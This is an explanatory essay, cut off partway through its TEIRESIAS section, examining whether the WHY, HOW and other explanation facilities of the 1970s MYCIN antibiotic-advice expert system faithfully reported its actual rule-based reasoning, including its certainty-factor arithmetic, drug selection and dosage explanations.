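# Did the explanations of MYCIN-era expert systems reveal their actual reasoning?

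## Rule-based expert systems and what an explanation could reveal

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialised advice by applying knowledge supplied by human experts. One of the best known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University wrote in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for serious infections. At any question, the physician could interrupt the program and have it display the piece of medical knowledge it was applying. An explanation like this could reveal the reasoning behind the advice in two ways, by accurately reporting what the program did or by giving the reasons why that was sensible, and it could succeed at either while failing at the other.

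*Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), the main record of the work, collects nearly a decade of experiments on MYCIN and its relatives. Its editors were Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist, and Edward Shortliffe, who took up the project as a medical student and made it his dissertation. The opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, defines an expert system by three design aims: it should solve complex problems at an expert's level, be understandable, and take in new knowledge easily. A program that gave excellent advice nobody could understand would therefore miss one of these aims.

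To choose an antibiotic, a physician first has to judge whether there is an infection worth treating, since healthy people carry bacteria and samples can be contaminated. If there is, the physician must identify the organism, list the drugs likely to work against it, and choose among them based on the patient's allergies, age and kidney function. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism definitely, and a very sick patient may not be able to wait. Physicians therefore reason from early clues, such as how the bacteria take up dye, their shape and whether they grow without oxygen.

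Many physicians prescribed antibiotics poorly. The MYCIN team cited a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti of a 500-bed community hospital, where 340 of 1,035 consecutive patients received antibiotics or similar drugs. A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13% of those treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. MYCIN was meant to stand in for an infectious-disease specialist when none was available.

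### One step of MYCIN's reasoning

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues divided a system of this kind into three parts. The first is a set of production rules, which are if-then statements that link findings to a conclusion. Each condition in the "if" half is called a clause. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, and the first of them came from two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. The second part is a data base, which holds general medical facts, what the user has typed in about the patient, and what the program has concluded so far. The third is the rule interpreter, which determines which rules to try and in what order, and then applies them.

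Rule 009, a short example, has two clauses: the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the dye in a standard laboratory stain), and it is a coccus (round). If both are true, there is strongly suggestive evidence, at a strength of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the genus *Neisseria*, which includes the bacteria that cause gonorrhoea and one form of meningitis.

The interpreter mostly worked by backward chaining. It started from a goal, found the rules that could settle that goal, and made their clauses the next goals. (Forward chaining runs the other way, from the known facts to whatever follows from them.) Suppose a laboratory has grown a single organism from a patient's blood and the goal is to identify it:

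1. A laboratory sometimes knows the identity already, so MYCIN puts the question to the physician, who types "unknown".
2. The interpreter fetches a stored list of every rule that can reach a conclusion about identity. Rule 009 is on it.
3. The first clause of Rule 009 concerns the stain. The data base has no value for it, so finding the stain becomes the new goal.
4. A stain is a laboratory result, which the interpreter requests from the user instead of trying to infer. The physician types "gramneg".
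5. The interpreter stores the answer, returns to Rule 009 and finds the first clause satisfied. It does the same for the organism's shape.
6. If the shape is coccus, the interpreter records *Neisseria* as a possible identity. If it is rod, the interpreter drops the rule.

MYCIN tries every rule that bears on a goal, even after one succeeds. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes two procedures that call each other. One checks a rule clause by clause, and the other obtains any value that a clause needs. The second may have to run more rules to do so, so a single goal can lead to a long chain of rules. A consultation starts when MYCIN tries to apply one top-level rule, whose first clause is that the patient has an organism requiring treatment.

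### Certainty factors

The 0.8 in Rule 009 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 measuring how strongly the evidence supports or opposes a conclusion. At +1 the conclusion is known to be true, and at −1 the evidence has in effect disproved it. Zero means either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against the conclusion balances. Cohen and Axline had used phrases such as "lends credence to" when they stated their rules, and the team needed a way to record these degrees of support.

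Physicians could also attach a certainty to their answers. When the interpreter applies a rule, it multiplies the certainty of the least certain clause by the rule's own certainty. If the stain is certain (1.0) but the physician is only fairly sure that the organism is round (0.6), Rule 009 gives *Neisseria* a certainty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

When a second rule also supports *Neisseria*, MYCIN combines the two. For positive certainty factors x and y the formula is

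x + y(1 − x)

If the second rule contributes 0.5, the result is 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74. The new evidence closes half of the gap between 0.48 and certainty, which is 1. The order of the rules does not affect the total, and the total never passes 1.

MYCIN's arithmetic for combining evidence could change its advice. The program originally kept separate totals of the evidence for and against a conclusion and subtracted one from the other. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a case in which eight or nine rules favour a hypothesis and bring the total to about 0.999. One opposing rule at 0.8 then cut it to 0.199. Since MYCIN treated any value of 0.2 or less as though nothing were known, that one rule cancelled the support of all the others. Bill van Melle, a member of the project, rewrote the formula for mixed evidence around 1977, which raised the result in the same case to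 0.99. The theory behind the numbers remained weak. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them.

A certainty factor could also reflect more than the strength of the evidence. Some came from published statistics on the incidence of disease, but the team acknowledged that most mixed probability with a judgment about costs and benefits. Their example is a rule for burn patients that points to *Pseudomonas* and leaves out several other organisms that can infect burns. The rule gives *Pseudomonas* extra weight so that the treatment will cover it, because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A physician who took the number as an estimate of likelihood alone would misread it.

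### Why the team wanted explanations

Explanation in MYCIN began as a debugging aid. Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in LISP, the project's programming language, which was useful only to programmers. The team recalled in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that they agreed at their weekly meetings that showing the rule in English would partly justify the question on the screen to a physician, and they devised a translator.

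The translator worked from templates. Each function and clinical attribute in the rule language had an English phrase with blanks in it, and the translator filled in the blanks and joined the phrases. It translated the LISP clause `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`, for example, into a statement that the organism's Gram stain is gram-negative. LISP made this easy because a LISP program can both run and read the same structure. This also meant that nobody had to write a separate English version of Rule 009, which could have come to differ from the rule that the interpreter applied.

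RULE showed only the current rule, and Shortliffe conceded that it could not explain any reason beyond that rule. A physician could learn that MYCIN asked for the stain to test for *Neisseria*, but not why it was trying to identify the organism.

In 1973, the year of the first journal article on MYCIN, G. A. Gorry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making*, an essay that the MYCIN team later described as a landmark. His group had experience with a program that advised on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, the formal weighing of probabilities and outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought it inadequate for helping clinicians in so complicated a field. Explanation was one of the problems he listed for any successor. If experts were to use and improve a program directly, he argued, it had to explain the reasons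 for its actions in terms a physician could understand. It also had to identify the steps of a deduction and the facts behind them, so that the expert could correct any that were wrong.

Gorry was thinking of the experts who build such a system. The MYCIN team extended his argument to the physicians who would eventually consult it, and admitted that RULE did not meet his standard. Over the next two years explanation became a major focus of the project, and Randall Davis, then a graduate student, replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW, that could follow the chain of goals further. In the grant application of October 1973, the team had already promised a program that could explain its knowledge and justify particular recommendations, and listed both under a single heading as if one facility could do both.

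By 1984 the team listed five overlapping purposes for explanation:

- *Understanding*: builders and users both need to know what is in the system in order to maintain it and use it well.
- *Debugging*: a set of rules grows piece by piece, and somebody has to find the faulty ones.
- *Education*: users who learn something from a program are likely to come back to it.
- *Acceptance*: people who find the reasoning sensible on several test cases will be readier to trust it on new ones.
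- *Persuasion*: physicians bear the moral and legal responsibility for what they do with the advice, so they must understand the grounds for it and sometimes need convincing.

In a survey, 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. This supported the emphasis on explanation, but it did not show whether MYCIN's explanations met that requirement.

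The five purposes do not all require the same kind of explanation. Finding a faulty rule requires seeing the rule that actually ran, however odd it looks, but a plausible account could win over a sceptical physician even if it had little to do with what happened inside the machine.

### Four questions to ask of an explanation

Machine learning researchers later developed terms for this difference. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They credited the distinction to Herman (2017) and to Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), and traced the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper. In their worst case, a judge receives a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but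 unfaithful explanation, and acts on it in the belief that it describes the machine's reasoning.

They also argued that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation is an approximation and loses something, so it is more useful to establish how faithful it is, and on which cases, than to call it faithful or unfaithful. They were writing about neural networks, whose workings are hard to observe. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps the same distinction for today's language models and still treats testing faithfulness as an open problem, because their workings are also hard to observe. MYCIN is an easier case, because a programmer could follow the interpreter from rule to rule and compare its steps with the explanation on the screen.

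The rules cited in an explanation may not be the ones that produced the output. A designer can attach a separate component that writes convincing reasons after the fact, such as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a text generator that learns from explanations people have written. Nothing guarantees that those reasons have any connection with the original decision. MYCIN produced its English from the stored rule itself, which helps, but the explanation must still cite the rule that led to the output.

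Even the printed rule omits a condition that could affect MYCIN's output. The English version of Rule 009 requires that the organism be a coccus and mentions no threshold, but the function that tests this clause requires a certainty above 0.2. If a physician entered "coccus" with a certainty of 2 out of 10, the rule would fail. The team had added the cut-off mainly to keep MYCIN from pursuing weak leads.

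A justification gives the reason a rule is correct, not just the fact that the program used it. An explanation could reproduce Rule 009 perfectly, including its threshold, without telling a medical student why a round gram-negative organism is likely to be *Neisseria*, or whether the 0.8 came from a count of cases or from Axline's judgment.

MYCIN's team did not claim that the program's explanations showed how a specialist thinks, though users might well have assumed so because the rules came from physicians and the explanations used physicians' terms. Scott and colleagues wrote that a consultation program need not imitate human reasoning, so long as it uses similar knowledge to reach similar answers. When Patrick Suppes, a professor on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the team on whether the certainty factors modelled how experts do think or how they ought to, its members replied that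 the factors modelled neither. They wanted a program that made good decisions and that physicians could follow.

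## MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN kept a record of its steps as it worked through a case, and most of its explanations came from that record. Scott and colleagues call it the history tree because it branches the way backward chaining does. The WHY and HOW commands let a physician move around the tree during a consultation. A larger facility, the general question answerer, took questions typed in English and drew on both the tree and the stored rules.

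Each node of the tree is a goal, such as finding the identity of an organism. The node lists the rules MYCIN tried for that goal and the number of any question it asked the physician about it. The node also records whether each rule succeeded and, if a rule failed, which clause made it fail. When a clause set up a new goal, MYCIN added a node for that goal beneath the rule that contained the clause.

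### Moving up and down the tree

The team's standard example concerns an organism from a blood culture. After 14 other questions, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. A physician who cannot see why this is relevant types WHY.

A bare "why" can mean several things, so MYCIN first restates the question as why it is important to determine whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. It then gives the goal one level up, which is to determine the organism's category, and Rule 037, which connects the two. It separates the rule's clauses that already hold from those still open. The clauses that already hold are that the organism is gram-negative, a rod, and facultative, meaning that it grows with or without oxygen. The open clause is that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital. If that also holds, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that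 the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of mostly gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*. Rule 037 also supports, at 0.1, the conclusion that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. MYCIN prints this last, after the word "also", because it has no bearing on the current goal.

A second WHY climbs one more level. MYCIN is using the category to identify the organism, through Rule 003. The rule requires that the blood came from a sterile source, a part of the body that normally has no bacteria, and this is already established. It also requires that the organism match at least one member of its category in its use of oxygen and its pattern of growth, which is still open. If it does, there is strong evidence (0.9) for each member that matches. By repeating WHY, the physician could climb to the top goal of the consultation.

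HOW traces the reasoning in the opposite direction from WHY. MYCIN numbers every clause it prints, so the physician can refer to a clause by its number. By typing HOW 1.3, the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative. The reply cites Rule 027, which had given certainty factors of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing only without oxygen). When the physician asks the same about the stain with HOW 1.1, MYCIN replies "You said so" and refers to question 11.

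Together, the two HOW answers distinguish what MYCIN inferred from what the physician typed, which helps anyone looking for the weak point in a conclusion. The 0.8 beside Enterobacteriaceae in the first WHY answer is the strength of Rule 037 before MYCIN allows for the rule's weakest clause. Because "facultative" has a certainty of only 0.8, the rule could contribute at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In Shortliffe's list of the wording that the translator attached to each range of numbers, this is a drop from "strongly suggestive", which starts at 0.8, to "suggestive", which covers 0.4 up to 0.8. The WHY display did not show the reduced figure. A physician could calculate it, but only by asking HOW 1.3 and knowing how MYCIN combined certainties.

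Scott and colleagues also print a drawing of part of the history tree for this consultation. It shows Rules 003 and 037 succeeding, so the physician must have answered that the infection did not come from the hospital. It also shows Rule 009, the *Neisseria* rule, failing at its first clause, which requires a gram-negative organism. This organism was gram-negative, so the rule should have failed at its second clause, which requires a round one. Presumably someone made the mistake while drawing the figure by hand.

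### What the translation left out

MYCIN's explanations to the physician were written with templates that could fit inside one another. In Shortliffe's example, an expert had said roughly that if you know where the organism entered the body, and which harmful bacteria usually live there, it is probably one of those, unless its stain, shape or use of oxygen suggest otherwise. The LISP version of this rule has two clauses. To translate the first, the program starts with the outermost function, whose template is in effect "the [blank] associated with [blank] is known". It fills the first blank with "list of likely pathogens" and the second with "the portal of entry of the organism", a phrase built from two smaller templates.

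The English version of the second clause is less clear. It requires that the organism and "the members you are considering" agree in stain, shape and use of oxygen. The quoted phrase refers to a list inside the program, not to anything the physician is considering. The first clause fills this list with candidate bacteria, and the second removes those that don't match. Shortliffe called the result "somewhat stilted" English, and a reader who had never seen the LISP code would have had trouble working out the expert's rule from it.

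The rule language had only 60 building blocks, so the programmers had to describe those instead of several hundred rules, and a new rule made from standard parts needed no description of its own. Another set of templates recorded what each part of a clause referred to. Van Melle explains in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* that the program could use these templates to read its own rules and find, for example, every rule that applies to blood cultures.

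A dialogue in van Melle's chapter shows how much one English word could hide. MYCIN asks whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, to a blood culture. The physician types WHY three times. MYCIN answers that it is trying to determine first whether the organism is a contaminant (Rule 039), then whether it is causing significant disease (Rule 032), and then which organisms need treatment (Rule 090). One of the Rule 090 clauses that MYCIN lists as established is that the identity of the organism is known.

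When the physician asks HOW, MYCIN answers that the physician was unsure of the organism's identity when asked, and that Rule 084 then concluded it was a group A streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.29. Few physicians would call that identity known. But the LISP function behind the word "known" applies the same 0.2 cut-off as the clauses of Rule 009, and 0.29 passes. According to Shortliffe, the team chose the 0.2 figure empirically. HOW shows the 0.29 but not the cut-off, so the physician cannot tell why MYCIN treated such a weak conclusion as known.

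### Questions after the advice

MYCIN started its general question answerer automatically at the end of a consultation, and the physician could also call it up earlier. It understood English only crudely. It used a dictionary of about 1,400 words to replace each word with a standard synonym, then matched the result against about 50 patterns to decide what sort of question it had. Weighted clues from the vocabulary then indicated which clinical attribute the physician had in mind. Each sort of question had its own routine, which the team called a specialist, that looked up the history tree or the rules and filled in an answer template.

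MYCIN had specialists that answered questions about what it had concluded, how it had reached a conclusion, how it had used a fact, why it had not looked into something, and what a particular rule had contributed. Its answers about how it had used a fact could be very detailed. For one organism's use of oxygen, MYCIN listed three rules that had used the fact, five that had failed because of it, and nine more that mentioned it but had failed for other reasons.

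To explain why it had not reached a conclusion, MYCIN retrieved every rule that could have led to it and checked what had happened to each. When asked why it had ruled out *Streptococcus*, it named one candidate, Rule 033, and offered to explain the failure. Rule 033 requires a round organism, and this one was already known to be a rod, "so the rule was never tried". That wording accurately distinguishes a rule MYCIN never started from one it tried and abandoned. By then the interpreter had a preview mechanism, which read through each rule's clauses beforehand and discarded any rule that the known facts already contradicted.

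Some of these answers made sense only as part of a series. In one example, the physician needs four answers, each accurate, to learn why MYCIN did not find out about a blood count. MYCIN did not need the count because only Rule 109 would have used it. Rule 109 bears on whether the organism is a contaminant, which MYCIN did not need to find out either. When the physician asks why not, MYCIN lists six rule numbers. One of them, Rule 159, failed because it applies only if a particular harmless skin bacterium is suspected. The physician then asks about that bacterium, and MYCIN confirms that it was not suspected.

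The most unusual reply concerns Rule 112. Asked why it had not used this rule for an organism, MYCIN reported that doing so would have caused circular reasoning, and offered to show the circle:

1. MYCIN was looking for the organism's identity and turned to Rule 021, which needed to know of an earlier organism that might have the same identity.
2. To find one it turned to Rule 005, which needed to know how the current organism used oxygen.
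3. For that it turned to Rule 031, which needed the organism's category.
4. For the category it turned to Rule 112, which needed the organism's identity.

To keep MYCIN from going round this loop forever, the interpreter kept a list of the attributes it was currently trying to determine and ignored any rule with a clause that depended on one of them. Which rule it ignored therefore depended on where it entered the loop. If the category had been the original goal, MYCIN would have used Rule 112 and skipped Rule 031. The answer is correct about the program but gives no medical reason for skipping Rule 112, because nothing was wrong with that rule.

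MYCIN could also correctly answer a different question from the one the physician meant. It treated a question as being about the current case only if the question named something in the case, such as ORGANISM-1. In one sample question, the user asks why MYCIN wants to know whether the patient has a fever of unknown origin. Because the question names nothing of that kind, MYCIN treated it as general and printed Rule 180, which uses this fact to reason about infection of the heart lining. It would have printed the same rule whether or not that rule had prompted the question on the screen. The WHY command would have given the physician the actual reason.

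The team knew about related faults in MYCIN's explanations. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes how MYCIN did not keep track of the dialogue, so users had to state the subject in every question. A simple question could also mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew, and MYCIN gave students and specialists the same answer. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) later built a prototype designed to fit its explanations to the person asking.

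### Working back from a certainty of 0.74

In another consultation the physician asks how MYCIN knows that the organism is *E. coli*. The answer lists three rules with a cumulative certainty beside each: 0.47 after Rule 021, 0.55 after Rule 084 and 0.74 after Rule 003. It also includes the certainty of 0.3 that the physician had given *E. coli* in answer to question 9.

These are running totals. They do not show directly how much each rule added, but the formula from the previous section, x + y(1 − x), can be turned round to find out. If the total was x before a rule ran and z afterwards, the rule contributed

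y = (z − x) / (1 − x)

MYCIN started from the physician's 0.3, although its answer prints that value at the bottom, which could suggest that it came last. MYCIN asks the physician for an organism's identity before it tries any rules, and Shortliffe explains that it stores typed answers and inferred values in the same form, so later evidence builds on both. The total confirms this order. Adding the 0.3 at the end would have given 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.82, but when the physician asked for the identity directly, MYCIN gave *E. coli* 0.74.

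| Evidence, in the order MYCIN combined it | Total afterwards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's answer to question 9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rule 021 | 0.47 | 0.17 / 0.70 = 0.24 |
| Rule 084 | 0.55 | 0.08 / 0.53 = 0.15 |
| Rule 003 | 0.74 | 0.19 / 0.45 = 0.42 |

MYCIN printed its totals to two decimal places, so contributions calculated from them could be off by about 0.02. Anyone who left out the physician's guess of 0.3 would credit Rule 021 with 0.47, nearly double its real contribution. That guess was the second largest piece of evidence for the conclusion, and a physician who took the 0.74 as independent confirmation of it would have counted it twice.

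The totals also depend on the order in which the rules ran, which was more or less arbitrary. If Rule 003 had run first, the total beside it would have been about 0.6 instead of 0.74, though each rule's contribution would have been the same.

Each rule's contribution combines the strength that the expert gave the rule with the certainty of the facts about this patient. If this was the same version of Rule 003 as in the hospital dialogue, with a strength of 0.9, then a contribution of 0.42 means that the certainty of its weakest clause was a little under 0.5. The physician would have had to ask more questions to see that.

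The full list of identities for the organism is even harder to interpret. It gives *E. coli* at 0.74, *Bacteroides* at 0.7, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* at 0.4 and five others, and the eight certainties add up to 2.51, although an organism can have only one identity. Shortliffe had written that the certainties of competing values for such an attribute could never add up to more than 1, but here they did. The figures accurately report what MYCIN had stored, but a physician could not read them as probabilities.

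### Did the answers match the run?

The main point in MYCIN's favour is that it recorded its steps while it reasoned, so nobody had to guess afterwards what it had done. Whenever a rule fired, the program stored the details of the conclusion with that rule, and for each question it asked the physician, it stored the rule that had led to the question. The English version of a rule, as with Rule 009, came from the rule itself, so the two stayed consistent.

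When a physician changed an earlier answer, MYCIN erased all its conclusions and reran the case from the beginning, reusing the answers that still stood. The team did this because removing one piece of evidence from a certainty total was too complicated. Rerunning the case also helped the explanations match the program's reasoning, because the record always described a single complete run.

For saved cases, however, MYCIN kept only what the physician had typed, and Shortliffe warns that newer rules could give different advice for the same answers. A physician who reopened a case a month later to ask about the original recommendation could therefore have received an accurate explanation of a new decision. The rules did change, and Rule 037 appears in three versions in the team's publications. One has the hospital clause, one begins by requiring that the category be unknown, and an older one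 requires an aerobic organism.

MYCIN's explanations relied on a description of the program that was not derived from the program itself. Scott and colleagues described three ways to give an explanation facility knowledge of how the interpreter works. It could read the interpreter's code, consult a stored description of it, or have the knowledge written into its own routines. MYCIN could read its rules but did not read its interpreter. Instead, each of its explanation routines, called specialists, contained a programmer's understanding of the relevant part of the interpreter: where to find the rules for an attribute, what can make a rule fail, and what can keep a rule from being tried.

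Unlike changes to the rules, changes to the interpreter did not automatically carry over into the explanations. If somebody changed the order in which the interpreter considered rules, or gave it a new reason to skip one, the explanations would describe the old behaviour until somebody rewrote the specialist. Such changes did happen. The preview mechanism was still a proposal in Shortliffe's mid-1970s account, but van Melle describes it as working, along with the unity path. Before trying a set of rules, MYCIN used the unity path to look for a chain of rules that would settle the matter with complete certainty, and if it found one it ignored the rest.

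The specialists seem to have reflected these two changes. Asked about Rule 178, which helps decide whether a culture came from a sterile source, MYCIN replied that it had not needed the rule because it had already established with certainty that the source was sterile. Scott and colleagues report no wrong answer caused by an out-of-date specialist. The danger of such an error is inferred from the design, but it is real because nothing in the program compared a specialist's assumptions with what the interpreter did.

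The risk that HOW would misrepresent MYCIN's reasoning was greatest when a physician asked how the program would establish a clause it had not yet reached. There was no record to consult, so the specialist retrieved the rules that the interpreter would be expected to choose and searched them for the relevant ones. The resulting explanation was a forecast, and the interpreter could depart from it, for instance if a later answer from the physician contradicted one of the rules.

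There was a smaller mismatch with WHY. Physicians were annoyed when MYCIN left basic questions until late, so the program asked for an organism's identity, stain and shape as soon as it learned of the organism, before any rule had called for them. Shortliffe defended this by arguing that the rules would have needed the answers anyway. Citing such a rule would give a fair reason for the question but would not explain its timing.

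### Drug selection, where there were no rules to show

Once MYCIN had decided which organisms to treat, it had to choose the drugs. The original program did this almost entirely in LISP code outside the rules. For each organism it looked for the drug most likely to work, counted drugs within 0.05 of each other as equal, favoured one that the patient was already taking, and broke any remaining ties using the experts' ranking of the drugs from 1 to 10. It then tried to cover several organisms with one drug. The checks for allergies and other reasons not to give a drug were rules, so MYCIN could explain why it had rejected a drug for an allergy but had no good way to explain why it had preferred one drug to another. This was a serious gap, because physicians consulted MYCIN to get a prescription.

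In *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, Clancey describes how each special case meant another patch to the therapy code, until the team was losing track of how any change would affect the advice and the logic had become too confusing to explain. Adding an explanation facility to the existing code would have been hopeless. Turning the code into rules did not seem right either, because choosing drugs means trying one combination after another. Clancey rewrote the whole procedure to give good advice through steps that were simple to describe.

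The new version first ranks the drugs for each organism separately, as first, second or third choices. It then proposes combinations in a fixed order: one first-choice drug, then two first-choice drugs, then a first and a second choice, then a first and a third, and so on. A combination must cover all the most likely organisms, contain no two drugs of the same class, and not be ruled out by anything about the patient, such as an allergy or pregnancy. The program recommends the first combination that meets these conditions, which, because of the fixed order, is the smallest and best-ranked one available. By Clancey's account, the program made acceptable recommendations for a library of more than 100 meningitis patients.

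The procedure recorded each decision for or against a drug, and a program called CHRONICLER collected these records by following a diagram of the steps. When asked why MYCIN had recommended chloramphenicol for *E. coli*, the program printed that the drug is a treatment of choice for *E. coli* in meningitis, that the organism was sensitive to it, and that nothing ruled it out. It then added that the drug was part of the combination that covered all the organisms with the fewest drugs.

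CHRONICLER's explanations did not follow the order of the program's steps. The program proposes a combination and then tests it, but the explanation gives the ranking, then the tests, then the proposal. Clancey chose this order to make the answer clearer. CHRONICLER also retrieved traces only from the pass that produced the recommendation, so its explanations left out earlier proposals that had failed. These departures are minor, and every reason in the answer did play a part in the choice.

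When asked a "why not" question about a drug, MYCIN gave a reason against the drug if it had one. For example, it had not given penicillin for a staphylococcus because it was not definite that the organism was sensitive to penicillin, and other drugs were much more desirable. When a physician asked about ampicillin with gentamicin for *E. coli*, MYCIN had no such reason. It replied that the combination was plausible and had not been explicitly rejected, but that the best therapy did not include it. It then asked the physician to enter a complete prescription for comparison.

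The physician's prescription combines a first choice and a third choice. MYCIN's combines a first and a second, which comes one place earlier in the fixed order, so it is better by that standard. MYCIN did not make this comparison during the run, because it stopped at its own combination before reaching ones like the physician's. However, the comparison uses the same ordering that produced the recommendation, so it gives the right reason for rejecting the physician's prescription, even though MYCIN never actually rejected it. Clancey adds that these comparisons should be phrased as positively as possible, to avoid irritating the user.

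Even after the rewriting, the program's explanations came from sentences a programmer had written, not from the code that ran. Each medical consideration had an English sentence with blanks for the drug and the organism, and only the programmer's care kept that sentence in agreement with the test in the code. Where a decision used MYCIN's rules, the program could also cite them. In the penicillin example, it cited two rules by number as the basis for the list of drugs to which the staphylococcus was sensitive.

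The fixed sentences also limited what the program could explain. It could not define drug sensitivity for a user who asked, or explain why a consideration had not applied. Clancey wanted to break each consideration into conditions that the program could read the way it read the clauses of a rule. It could then have explained, for example, that a drug had dropped in rank because the organism was only moderately sensitive to it, even though the patient was already taking that drug.

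Physicians supplied the criteria in these explanations, but they did not rank them and were unsure how to settle conflicts between them. Clancey's team imposed the ranking and the sequence of proposals. The explanations described that framework accurately, but their medical phrasing made the framework sound more like established practice than it was.

### Explaining a dose

MYCIN relied even less on rules to calculate doses. It originally recommended normal adult doses. Sharon Bennett, a clinical pharmacist on the project, then worked with Carli Scott to adjust them for age and kidney function. Their paper, *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection*, shows what the program printed when a physician asked how it had calculated a dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. Some of the calculation was too mathematical for rules, so special functions handled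 it, and the team adapted them to display their working. Rules that contributed to the calculation, such as Rule 104 on body surface area, could include a written justification and a reference.

The answer starts from the normal dose, 1.7 mg per kilogram, which for a patient of 70 kg is 119 mg every eight hours. It gives the patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, as 42.7, against an average of 100 and a minimum of 80 for his age group. The patient therefore has impaired kidneys. The next figure is Q, the rate at which he eliminates the drug as a fraction of the normal rate:

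Q = (a + b × 42.7) / (a + b × 100)

Here a is the fraction of the drug lost each hour by routes other than the kidneys, and b is how fast elimination rises with kidney function. MYCIN gives Q as 0.57. It either multiplies the dose by Q or keeps the dose and divides the interval by Q, which lengthens it from eight hours to 14. These calculations match the two regimens it recommended, 70 mg every eight hours or 119 mg every 14 hours, after the program rounds the reduced dose to 1.0 mg per kilogram.

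The formula does not produce those doses. With the listed values of 0.007 for a and 0.0022 for b, Q is 0.44, and the patient would need about 53 mg every eight hours or 119 mg every 18 hours. Moving the decimal point one place in either constant would account for the difference, so this may just be a misprint in the published example. But a program that displayed one constant and calculated with another would produce the same result, and for a drug that is toxic at high levels, it would matter which of the two had happened. A physician could catch the discrepancy with a pocket calculator because the answer included the formula and every number in it. If MYCIN had replied only that it had lowered the dose because of poor kidney function, the physician could not have caught the discrepancy from the reply.

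## TEIRESIAS and explanation for the people who built the rules

A physician who spotted an error like the one in the gentamicin dose could only report it to a programmer. MYCIN's rules were LISP code, so the experts who supplied them worked through an assistant, who told them what the program had done and turned their corrections into code. Randall Davis, who had written WHY and HOW, built a second program to take over much of the assistant's work. He named it TEIRESIAS, after the blind seer in *Oedipus the King*. With it, an expert who disagreed with MYCIN's conclusion could trace the error to a faulty or missing rule, then correct or add the rule in a restricted form of English.

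Davis's *Introduction* (1980), a chapter he drafted for a book published in 1982, compares the expert to a teacher who sets a student new problems, asks for the reason behind a step, and corrects any mistakes. It lists four kinds of fault an expert might find: missing knowledge, incorrect knowledge, a rule vocabulary too limited to express something, and a bug in the rule interpreter. TEIRESIAS had no tools for repairing the interpreter, which Davis assumed to be sound.

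### From a wrong conclusion to a missing rule

Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, prints a complete session. The patient has bacteria in his blood, gram-negative rods that grow with or without oxygen and probably entered through the gut. He did not catch the infection in hospital. MYCIN names two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list, and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a species of *Proteus* should. He then lets TEIRESIAS guide the search:

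1. TEIRESIAS starts with *Pseudomonas*, because Davis had found that one fault behind an unwanted answer often causes other errors too.
2. It displays the rule responsible, Rule 184. If the organism's category is unknown, and it is a gram-negative rod that grows with or without oxygen, there is weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas*. The expert confirms that the rule is correct.
3. Asked whether the rule should have failed for this patient, the expert says yes, at the clause about the category. MYCIN should have concluded that the organism was one of the Enterobacteriaceae.
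4. TEIRESIAS finds two rules that could have reached that category and marks the clause where each one failed. Rule 116 covers meningitis in babies up to two months old when the stain and shape are unknown. Rule 050 requires that the patient caught the infection in hospital.
5. The expert judges that both rules are correct and that both were right to fail. A rule must therefore be missing, and TEIRESIAS requests one that would give this organism the category Enterobacteriaceae.

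At each step the expert had to approve what MYCIN did or point out what was wrong with it. Davis contrasts this with asking an expert what a program should know about patients, a question so broad that it is hard to answer. An expert could also search without guidance, using WHY and HOW, as Davis shows in *Explanation* (1980), another chapter of the same book. In this mode HOW also listed the rules that had failed, which it normally left out because most users didn't need them.

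The record could not show which repair was best. Rule 050 counts a hospital-acquired infection as evidence for Enterobacteriaceae, but the version of Rule 037 in the WHY example counts an infection acquired outside the hospital as evidence for the same family. That version would have classified this organism at once, so it was evidently not in the rule set Davis used. An expert who remembered it might have questioned the hospital clause in Rule 050 instead of writing a new rule.

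Davis planted the fault himself by deleting a rule and every reference to it, and he also played the expert. The session shows that the tools could work, but it is weak evidence that a physician could have used them on an unplanned fault. In his closing chapter, *Conclusions* (1980), Davis concedes that TEIRESIAS was still rough and that no users had tested it rigorously. He adds that new experts needed time to get used to how MYCIN divided up medicine, and that until then the human assistant had to reinterpret what they said as well as translate it.

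### Adding the rule in English

The expert types two conditions: the infection is primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood with no known source elsewhere), and the culture came from a normally sterile site. He concludes that the category is Enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty of 0.8.

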